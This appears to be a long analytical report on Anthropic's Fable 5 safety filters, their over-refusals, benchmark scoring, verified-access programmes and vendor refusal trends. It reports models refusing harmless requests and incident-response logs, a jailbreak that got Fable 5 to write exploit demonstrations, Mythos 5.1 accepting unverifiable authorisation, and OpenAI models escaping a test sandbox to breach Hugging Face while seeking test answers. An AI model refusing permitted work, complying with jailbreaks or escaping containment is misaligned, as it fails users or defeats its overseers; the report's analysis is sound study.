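Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but Mythos 5, which has its cybersecurity filters lifted, went only to vetted defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. Since April, Anthropic had restricted an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to the same programme because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Without strong filters, Anthropic presumably could not have sold Fable 5, so the refusals also made some business possible.

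The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests, whether or not they looked dangerous.

This caution did protect against misuse. An outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, and the model complied with none of them. It still complied with none when the tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

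Anthropic reported that these filters switched users to Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions. Goldman reported that the hidden limits on AI-development work affected 0.03% of traffic, a different measure that isn't directly comparable. The technology site Noqta put the figure for those limits at 0.05% of tasks, but Goldman's is better supported. Anthropic's revised system card gives no percentage for the visible filter that replaced the hidden limits.

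A session can contain many requests, so the filters probably blocked far fewer than 5% of requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being blocked, a 5% session rate would mean about 0.26% of requests were blocked. The 5% figure is also an average, and rates differ widely between users. A lawyer might never be blocked, while a virologist might be blocked in almost every conversation.

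### Harmless requests and hidden limits

Complaints began within hours. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Noqta reported that a researcher had triggered a filter with the single word "Hello", and an immunologist with the word "cancer". The filters read more than the user's message, so "Hello" may not have caused the researcher's block.

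Osmani listed more cases in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5* after several weeks of use. Fable 5 had passed him to Opus when he asked "What is a cell?", when he wanted help with nicotine withdrawal, when he was building a calculator for clinical-trial statistics, and when a program contained a variable named "DNA". These are plainly over-refusals, though a list of examples doesn't show how common they were. Osmani still kept using the model and called it the best tool he had for hard problems.

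The hidden limits on AI-development work caused more anger than the visible filters. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the newsletter Interconnects, called the visible filters frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated aims, and considered the hidden limits the damaging part. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter and builds open models, told his followers that losing access "in an under the table fashion" was appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

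Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the limits. In a statement preserved by the software developer Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower and produce very few false positives. When Anthropic apologised and made the filter visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new version.

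The complaints therefore led to a change that probably increased over-refusal. In return, customers got an honest signal and developers got a labelled refusal that a router can act on. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals, which it has not done.

### Withdrawal and return

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both new models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

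The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around part of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. James (2026), in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, reported that presidential adviser David Sacks said the government had warned Anthropic and the company had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak wasn't serious.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives evidence for that defence. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, blocking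 those requests protected almost nobody, because an attacker could have used a cheaper model.

Anthropic blocked them anyway by training a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It conceded that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

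Anthropic calls its approach a "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 already had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and the July classifier added to it. A vendor worried only about losing customers would probably not have made that change to its flagship coding model, but Anthropic had just lost more than two weeks of sales over what it regarded as a minor gap.

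### How evaluators scored the refusals

Organisations that test models had to decide how to score refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. For one set, it let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and for the other, it counted each refusal as a failure.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
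|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The overall index fell by only 0.22 percentage points because few of its tasks cover the filtered subjects. GPQA Diamond consists of biology, chemistry and physics questions, and Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. The 37.6-point difference is the share of GPQA questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the test. These questions are standard exam material.

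The choice of score could decide where a router sends a whole category of traffic. A router trained on the first column would rank Fable 5 among the best models for science. One trained on the second would send science questions to almost any other model, including the physics questions that Fable 5 answers well. Both columns are accurate, since the first shows what a developer gets from Anthropic's API with a fallback set up and the second shows what they get without one.

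Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published only blended scores. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and still came first with 64.9. Fable 5 also set a record of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, despite refusing 9% of the questions. A blended score is useful to a buyer who will use the fallback, but it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would answer the refused questions if a later filter allowed them.

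Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from those that Opus 4.8 took over after Fable 5 refused. The pass rate was 22.8% on the first group and 17.6% on the second, or 22.0% overall. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the first group and 24.0% overall. The refusals thus widened Fable 5's deficit from 1.0 to 2.0 points, but it would have been slightly behind without them.

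The evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the pass rates. If 35% of tasks had switched to Opus 4.8, the combined pass rate would have been about 21.0%, but the reported 22.0% implies that only about 15% switched. The 35% figure may come from a different run, or it may include refusals that didn't trigger a switch to Opus 4.8.

BridgeMind, a benchmark project, reran its coding tests the day after Fable 5's return in July. rentierdigital.xyz reported that the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and the refactoring score (for reorganising existing code) from 73.6 to 38.4. Nine of the 12 debugging tasks switched to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind gave each of those a zero. Perfect scores on the other three would produce an average of 25, so the rerouting accounts for nearly all of the fall in the debugging score. Twelve tasks are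 too few to estimate how often ordinary programmers would be rerouted, but the result fits Anthropic's warning about coding and debugging.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to test Fable 5 because of a new rule that Anthropic keep all traffic to models of this class for 30 days. The rule would have put the foundation's private questions on Anthropic's servers. Some companies with confidential data may have avoided Fable 5 for the same reason, so a drop in its usage could have a cause other than refusals.

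### Did the refusals move users to OpenAI?

Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, has claimed that Fable 5's refusals drove users to OpenAI, citing a fall from 95% to 73%. These figures appear to be Anthropic's share of AI use within SemiAnalysis, not across the market.

Such a share can change quickly. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes a handful of SemiAnalysis employees who each spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day on AI, while others spend almost nothing. If one person who accounted for 22% of the firm's use changed tools, that alone would produce the whole fall. The choices of a few heavy users at one technology firm can't show what customers in general did, though Patel's colleagues may well have left because of refusals, since they would know their own reasons.

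Much else also changed in the launch week besides refusals. Fable 5 was expensive, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Its launch brought the data-retention rule and the row over hidden limits, and Anthropic withdrew it on the fourth day. After that, all its users had to use something else, whether or not Fable 5 had ever refused their requests.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the suspension based on OpenRouter's daily data, allows a rough check. It covers prompt tokens for eight vendors.

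| Week | Anthropic | OpenAI | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June (before launch) | 19.1% | 3.4% | – |
| 9–15 June (launch and withdrawal) | 20.7% | 2.9% | – |
| 16–22 June (Fable 5 unavailable) | 17.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 June (Fable 5 unavailable) | 17.6% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's share fell slightly and Anthropic's rose in Fable 5's launch week, when the model was on sale and refusing these customers. If refusals had sent many of them to OpenAI, its share should have risen. Anthropic lost share only in the following two weeks, when nobody could use Fable 5. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face later used, also came out in those weeks at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. The study concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost, but weekly shares can't show which customers went where. OpenRouter's data also leave out subscriptions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding tools,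 so a move like the one Patel describes could have happened there without appearing in the data.

Spending data don't show a large loss either. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* uses records from Ramp, which manages corporate spending. In July, 43.5% of US businesses in its index paid Anthropic, up 1.1 percentage points from June, and 39.7% paid OpenAI, up 0.2 points. These figures count paying companies, so a company that halved its use of Claude would still count.

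Fable 5 sold poorly. In its first month back, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending, so they paid about twice as much per token for it as for Anthropic's other models. Ramp Economics Lab blames the price, which was twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals probably contributed too, though the data don't show this. When a filter redirects a request to Opus, Anthropic bills the answer as Opus, so a strict filter lowers Fable 5's share even if the customer stays with Anthropic.

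Some users did move to OpenAI in the summer, but observers gave reasons other than refusals. On 12 July, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was gaining users "simply due to the uncertainty that surrounds Fable access". Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only a few days after the model returned and then charged extra for it, while OpenAI was temporarily lifting a usage limit on its plans. Developers told The Information that they were leaving Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for OpenAI's Codex because Codex had become better at long and complex tasks.

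Anthropic probably lost some work in security and biology, where Fable 5 refused most. The public data don't support a larger claim. When Fable 5 refused a user in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered in the same conversation, so the user would have had much less reason to leave.

### Later changes to the filters

Anthropic promised at launch to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. Its record over the next three months is mixed:

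| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with an unusually large safety margin | More than on earlier Claude models |
| 11 June | Anthropic announces a visible filter for AI-development work | More false positives |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More, especially in coding and debugging |
| 6 August | Anthropic updates the biology classifier | Probably fewer |
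| 1 September | Fable 5.1 keeps its filters for biology and cybersecurity | No clear change |

The biology filter has loosened most clearly. At launch it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Since the August update, Anthropic has said it targets a large fraction of "dual-use" biology, meaning work such as virology and drug design that could serve either medicine or weapons. Blocked biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which is better at biology than Opus 4.8, so users lose less with each refusal. Even so, Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

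Anthropic reports a low false positive rate for biology, but needless blocks on biologists may not be rare. If Anthropic's filter is meant to catch all dual-use virology, Anthropic would not count a block on a vaccine researcher as a false positive, even though the researcher would consider it an over-refusal.

Filters also changed on the cheaper Opus models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 diverts cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5. Opus 5 lets users scan source code for flaws but still diverts requests to write exploits or test a system by attacking it. The next version, Opus 5.5, was better at biology, and Anthropic gave it biology filters similar to Fable 5's. Opus 5 doesn't have these filters. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* attributes the stricter filters to the model's greater ability. Customers who upgraded from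 Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could therefore have more biology requests refused.

Commercial pressure may have hastened the August update, but Anthropic had planned from the start to narrow the filter, and there was no sign of lost sales in biology before the change. Determining whether the update corrected excess caution or weakened protection would require measuring compliance with harmful requests before and after 6 August. The case does not support the prediction that a leading vendor loosens its filters as soon as customers complain.

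### Hugging Face and the refused logs

The attackers in Hugging Face's July break-in turned out to be OpenAI's own models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that they escaped from an isolated environment while OpenAI was testing them. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and they were looking for the answers to the test.

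*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused to analyse the attack logs. Opus could not serve as a fallback because its own filters also blocked the logs. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days.

The direct loss to the vendor was tiny. If each of the 17,000 log entries was 500 tokens long, reading the whole log once on Fable 5 would have cost about $85. Repeated passes and written answers would have cost more, but still very little compared with what a company spends on a serious break-in.

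The publicity could matter much more. SANS, which trains security professionals, wrote that the trouble with refusals was the part of the story every head of security would recognise first. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes Hugging Face advising other defenders to have a capable model of their own available. Cisco Talos's essay on the safety penalty gives similar advice. If many companies follow it, hosted models could lose most incident-response work, including the requests they would have answered. Nobody has yet published a count of the companies that have done so.

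Protecting sensitive data is another reason to run a model in-house. A break-in log can contain passwords and customer data, and Hugging Face saw keeping that data on its own servers as an advantage. Some companies would run their own model for that reason alone, but Hugging Face tried the hosted models first, so the refusals were the deciding factor.

The switch was possible only because a good open-weight model was available. Sherman points out that if the US had banned Chinese models, as some in Washington propose, Hugging Face would have been left with the American ones that refused. He accepts that Chinese models may have hidden flaws, but before policymakers restrict them, he wants tests of whether American models help defenders, informed by working security staff. Such tests might have caught this problem, which most published tests of over-refusal would miss.

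### When attackers send the same requests

Hugging Face said the filters failed because they couldn't distinguish a person responding to an attack from the attacker. A rival criminal could learn which commands worked from the same log a defender uses to find out which passwords to change.

Anthropic designed Fable 5's filters to block openly harmful requests and also requests that are clearly about cybersecurity but could be defensive, such as finding vulnerabilities, so it was foreseeable that they would refuse incident responders. Still, explaining commands that an attacker has already run seems less dangerous than writing new ones, and a filter that could tell the two apart would avoid blocking many defenders.

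Whether the refusals protect anyone depends partly on what attackers can get elsewhere. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

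This evidence supports both sides of the argument. Attackers who run an open model aren't subject to a vendor's filter, so strict filters on hosted models burden defenders without stopping those attackers. But other attackers pay for stolen or resold access to hosted models, which suggests that some of those models offer something the open ones don't. The attacks were also conventional, perhaps partly because filters keep attackers from using the strongest models' hacking skills. The agency's findings can't show how many more attacks there would be if Fable 5 had no cybersecurity filter.

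Refusing routine tasks that open models already do well probably hurts defenders more than it hurts attackers. Hugging Face's success with GLM-5.2 shows that reading a log is one of these tasks. A strict filter is easier to justify for skills that only the strongest models have, such as building a chain of new exploits.

### Verified access

Vendors have responded to defenders mainly with verified access, which gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. This approach takes into account who is asking, which a filter that reads only the request cannot do.

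In an invented example, a filter blocks 40% of legitimate security requests. Verified organisations send 60% of these requests, and the vendor relaxes the filter for them so that it blocks only 5% of their requests. The over-refusal rate across all legitimate security requests falls from 40% to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%. Harmful compliance need not rise, as long as the vetting works and nobody steals or resells a verified account.

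Anthropic has several such programmes, each with its own limits:

| Programme | Who can join | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Mythos 5 without cybersecurity filters |
| Cyber Verification Program | Applicants with a legitimate defensive purpose | Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations doing legitimate life sciences research | Anthropic's most capable models for internal research |

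OpenAI has a similar programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February 2026 and is open to companies and to individuals who verify their identity.

Anthropic's coverage has several gaps. The Cyber Verification Program doesn't include Opus 5.5, so a verified security team has to choose between the newer model and the looser filter. The Life Sciences Verification Program is for organisations, which apparently leaves out independent researchers. After the June suspension, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations, so defenders elsewhere had to wait. Mythos-class models also have the 30-day retention rule, which may be unacceptable to a company handling stolen passwords. Opus 5 can be used under an arrangement where Anthropic keeps no data.

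Timing is probably the largest problem. A company under attack needs help within hours and can't wait for a vendor to review an application, so it has to apply before anything goes wrong. But Hugging Face wrote that it hadn't anticipated the refusals. Setting up an open-weight model in advance also takes work, but it needs nobody's permission. Routers make access harder because Anthropic grants it to particular customers, so a request sent through a router's shared account will probably go through the ordinary filter.

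Anthropic is also making its ordinary filters on Opus 5 and 5.5 depend partly on "account trust signals". If the signals work, a customer with a long record of security work could get fewer refusals without applying for anything. New customers would gain the least, and they also have the least reason to stay after a refusal.

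## Do vendors advertise and train for fewer refusals?

Most large vendors have at some point promised fewer needless refusals, and they also train their models to refuse less. Anthropic had been making this promise since 2024, though it loosened Fable 5's filters slowly. In some areas, such as requests about crime, published test results are consistent with vendors correcting needless refusals. For sexual content and graphic violence, there are some signs that safeguards have weakened. Vendors mostly attribute the changes to user complaints and don't mention losing customers to rivals.

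### What vendors promise

A vendor may promise to stop refusing harmless requests, decide to permit more kinds of content, or offer almost no restrictions. These are different changes, and only the first can be made without answering requests the vendor used to consider harmful.

Anthropic advertised fewer refusals when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. The New Straits Times reported that the company acknowledged "unnecessary refusals" by its earlier models and described the new ones as significantly less likely to refuse borderline prompts. On harmless prompts from WildChat, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of about 25% for its previous model and less than half that for the new generation. Claude-3-opus still refused most of OR-Bench's hard prompts.

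Meta said in April 2024 that Llama 3 had far fewer false refusals than Llama 2, which had refused requests about how to kill a Python process. A year later it advertised that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025).

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the March announcement of a new version of ChatGPT's most used model, says the model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals". In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant first explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, then gave the standard formulas. The new model asked for the arrow's speed and started calculating. OpenAI concedes that the old model eventually answered, so the improvement in this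 example is mostly in tone.

Sexual content is the main case of a vendor planning to permit more. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting that December. In March 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had not introduced adult content and had no date for it. In August OpenAI was still using an extra safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from ChatGPT's users.

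xAI has gone further in its marketing. It introduced Grok in November 2023 as a chatbot that would answer "spicy" questions most other AI systems reject. Venice, a chatbot service built largely on open-weight models, advertises its AI as uncensored, and Nous Research used its own RefusalBench scores to promote Hermes 4. For these companies, rivals' refusals are part of the sales pitch.

Other vendors advertise caution, sometimes alongside fewer refusals. Three months after the Claude 3 launch, Axios' *Claude, Anthropic's ChatGPT rival, has many scruples* (2024) described Anthropic as priding itself on stronger ethical guardrails. In September 2026, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, presented the model as the most intelligent "and aligned" in the world. One user replied sarcastically that everyone must be excited to see cybersecurity refusals rise from about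 50% to 94%, but gave no source for the figures.

### How training reduces over-refusal

A developer can add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data. If every training example containing the word "kill" should be refused, a model can get a perfect score by refusing anything with that word in it. Adding "How do I kill a Python process?" with a proper answer makes that shortcut fail, so the model has to learn to distinguish killing a process from killing a person. The labels have to be right, because a harmful request mislabeled as harmless trains the model to comply with it.

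Developers can also penalise needless refusals during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and a grader scores them. Suppose a useful answer to a harmless request earns 1 point, a harmful answer loses L points, a justified refusal earns nothing, and a needless refusal loses c points. If the model estimates a probability q that the request is harmful, the expected scores are:

- Answering: (1 − q) − q·L
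- Refusing: −(1 − q)·c

Answering scores higher whenever q < (1 + c)/(1 + c + L). With L = 19, the model should answer if q is below 5% when needless refusals carry no penalty, and below about 9.5% when the penalty is c = 1. The penalty makes the model answer more requests of every kind, including some harmful ones, unless it also gets better at estimating q. Look-alike examples can improve those estimates, but a vendor that only increases the penalty raises the threshold without improving them.

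OpenAI changed what the grader judges. In older training, the model learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). This works badly when the intent is unclear. For example, a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display could be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives (OpenAI, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*).

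Safe-completion training judges the safety of the answer, whatever the user's intent, and rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. A simplified version of the reward is helpfulness × safety, with both scored from 0 to 1. The numbers here are invented:

| Reply to the fireworks question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures and a working ignition design | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
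| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation, with advice to follow the manufacturer's instructions | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

OpenAI first used the method in GPT-5, in August 2025. It compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, an older model trained to refuse, and also ran controlled experiments. It reports that answers were much more helpful overall and safer, especially when a request could serve good or bad ends, and that failures were less severe. The controlled experiments are better evidence than the comparison with o3, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training.

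The method also makes refusal rates harder to interpret. A test may count a general explanation as an answer even if it omits what the user needed, so a model can appear to refuse less without helping users more. The method affects routing too, because a router with a fallback list almost never tries another model after receiving general advice. A vendor that replaces flat refusals with partial answers can therefore keep requests it might otherwise lose to another model, without answering a larger number of harmful ones. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for the change.

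Newer training can make how cautious a model is depend on the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. In principle, this lets everyone else get fewer refusals, but a security researcher flagged by mistake would get more.

### OpenAI's error rates

OpenAI's older evaluations scored each model on how often it avoided unsafe output and how often it complied with harmless requests. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) includes only the safety score, so OpenAI advertised fewer needless refusals without publishing a rate for them.

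The safety scores can be turned into the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies:

| Type of request | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 34.4% | 16.8% | 7.9% |
| Violent crime | 3.8% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Self-harm | 12.6% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Sexual content | 7.0% | 7.4% | 13.4% |
| Graphic violence | 11.1% | 14.8% | 21.9% |

OpenAI chose these prompts because its existing models handled them badly, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on sexual content and self-harm, and considers the increases for violent crime and graphic violence statistically weak. It saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm in trials with real users.

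This release is partly consistent with weaker safeguards. OpenAI set out to reduce refusals, and the model complied with harmful requests for sexual content nearly twice as often as before. But it complied less than half as often with harmful requests about nonviolent crime, which would not happen if it had become less cautious overall.

Later models mostly reversed the increases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), its August update, retests several of ChatGPT's everyday models on one set of prompts:

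| Type of request | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (launch) | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 6.6% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Violent crime | 9.9% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Self-harm | 15.4% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Sexual content | 11.2% | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gore | 18.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% |

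Figures from the two tables can't be combined, because OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test prompts change over time. GPT-5.3 Instant's self-harm rate, for example, is 10.5% in the March results and 15.4% in the August ones. Within the August table, the rates for both kinds of crime and for self-harm more than halved between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for sexual content and gore rose with GPT-5.5 Instant, fell sharply with its May update and had risen again by August. If OpenAI is accepting weaker protection to reduce refusals, it appears to be doing so for content in which many adults would see little harm. The table has no over-refusal rates, so it can't show whether the models also refused fewer harmless requests.

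OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) estimates violation rates in ordinary traffic. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 write new final replies, and counted violations with an automatic labeller. Both models answered the same prompts, so a difference can't come from users asking for worse things. Violations stayed about level overall, but those for sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, or two more in every 10,000. OpenAI checked many categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so even this increase could be due to chance.

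GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of correction. OpenAI again measured both errors in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, refused fewer harmless ones and added fewer needless caveats. OpenAI chose and labelled the test prompts itself, so an independent test of both rates would be more convincing.

The Astra comparison also leaves out the filters around the model, which OpenAI has been tightening. Its July filters for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI admitted that this could interfere with legitimate use and let users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. An engineer could therefore face more refusals from OpenAI in the same year that its models became better at avoiding them.

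### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic reported both rates for successive Opus models in 2025. The figures in the table come from its system cards for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5.

| Model | Over-refusal (f) | Harmful compliance (h) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.05% | 2.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08% | 1.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.23% | 0.22% |

Harmful compliance fell by more than 90%, while over-refusal rose slightly. The first rise is well within the margin of error. The second is harder to judge because Anthropic's later results put Opus 4.1 at 0.13%, which suggests that the test or its reporting had changed. These results don't look like a vendor giving up protection to refuse less.

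By then Claude models were getting nearly all of these requests right, so the tests could hardly show further progress. With Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic added harder sets of harmful and harmless requests, and scores on those can't be compared with the older ones. Anthropic's own comparisons between models give a rougher picture of what happened next:

| Model (2026) | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
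|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, cybersecurity requests in Claude Code | Higher than Sonnet 4.6 | Much lower than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low | Similar to earlier models, but worse on suicide and self-harm |
| Opus 5 | Among the lowest of recent models | Comparable to Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Rare | Somewhat higher than recent models on single requests |

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 became more cautious in both respects. Mythos 5.1 is the most likely case of weakening. Anthropic also found that it cooperates with misuse, and accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation, somewhat more readily than Opus 5. But over-refusal was already so low that Anthropic had little to gain by tolerating more compliance with harmful requests, so the change seems at least as likely to be a side effect of training as a commercial decision.

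These low over-refusal rates don't apply to every customer, because filters can also block harmless requests. In Weidener and colleagues' biology test, a filter blocked most of the harmless requests sent to Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without the strictest filters. Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, has a cybersecurity filter that blocks fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch. The filter also now lets users look for flaws in source code, but it still blocks more than the filter on Opus 5.

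Both vendors fix some of the remaining problems only in their own apps. Anthropic largely dealt with Fable 5's worse replies about suicide and self-harm by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. OpenAI's extra safeguard against sexual content is part of ChatGPT. Developers who use Claude through its API, directly or through a router, normally write their own system prompt and may omit such instructions. If a model becomes more permissive, people using it through a router may therefore have less protection than those using the vendor's app.

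### Reasons vendors give

OpenAI attributed the March 2026 change to feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could safely answer and sounded preachy. It did not name a competitor or mention lost business. Altman similarly justified allowing erotica by saying that strict limits had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people.

Anthropic also responded to complaints in its June apology, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company wrote that it knew the refusals were frustrating and was adjusting its biology and cybersecurity filters to "trigger less often on harmless requests". It asked users to report mistakes with a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. These reports are more useful than traffic data for correcting mistakes because they identify particular refusals that Anthropic can review, although people with harmful intent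 can also file appeals.

Meta's stated reason was political. 404 Media quotes its claim that leading models have historically "leaned left" on debated topics. Meta mentioned a competitor only to say that Llama 4's political lean was now comparable to Grok's. Gizmodo connected the change to Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with the Trump administration, and the AI researcher Alex Hanna told Axios that it was a "blatant ideological play". A company can therefore reduce refusals to please a government, even if it isn't losing customers.

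xAI's conduct is the closest to open competition over refusals. It advertised Grok by contrast with other companies' models, and it changed grok-4-fast's system prompt and asked for a retest after a poor SpeechMap score. A ranking is still different from lost sales, and xAI may simply have wanted the model to behave like its other ones.

In the other cases, the role of competition is still an inference. A vendor with strong rivals has good reason to act on complaints before customers leave, but a vendor with no rivals might also fix a product that annoys people. Internal records would be better evidence, especially if they showed managers considering cancellations or lost API traffic when they set a filter's threshold. None of these vendors mentions routers in its explanation.

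## When does competition correct excess caution, and when does it weaken protection?

Vendors rarely mention rivals when they explain why their models refuse less, so theory is the best guide to what strong competition would do. Whether competition corrects over-refusal or weakens protection depends mainly on how much damage a harmful answer does and how much of that damage the vendor bears.

### The race argument

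*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

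A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth e times the safety level. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

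safety × e/μ = 1/n, so safety = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know more. For μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

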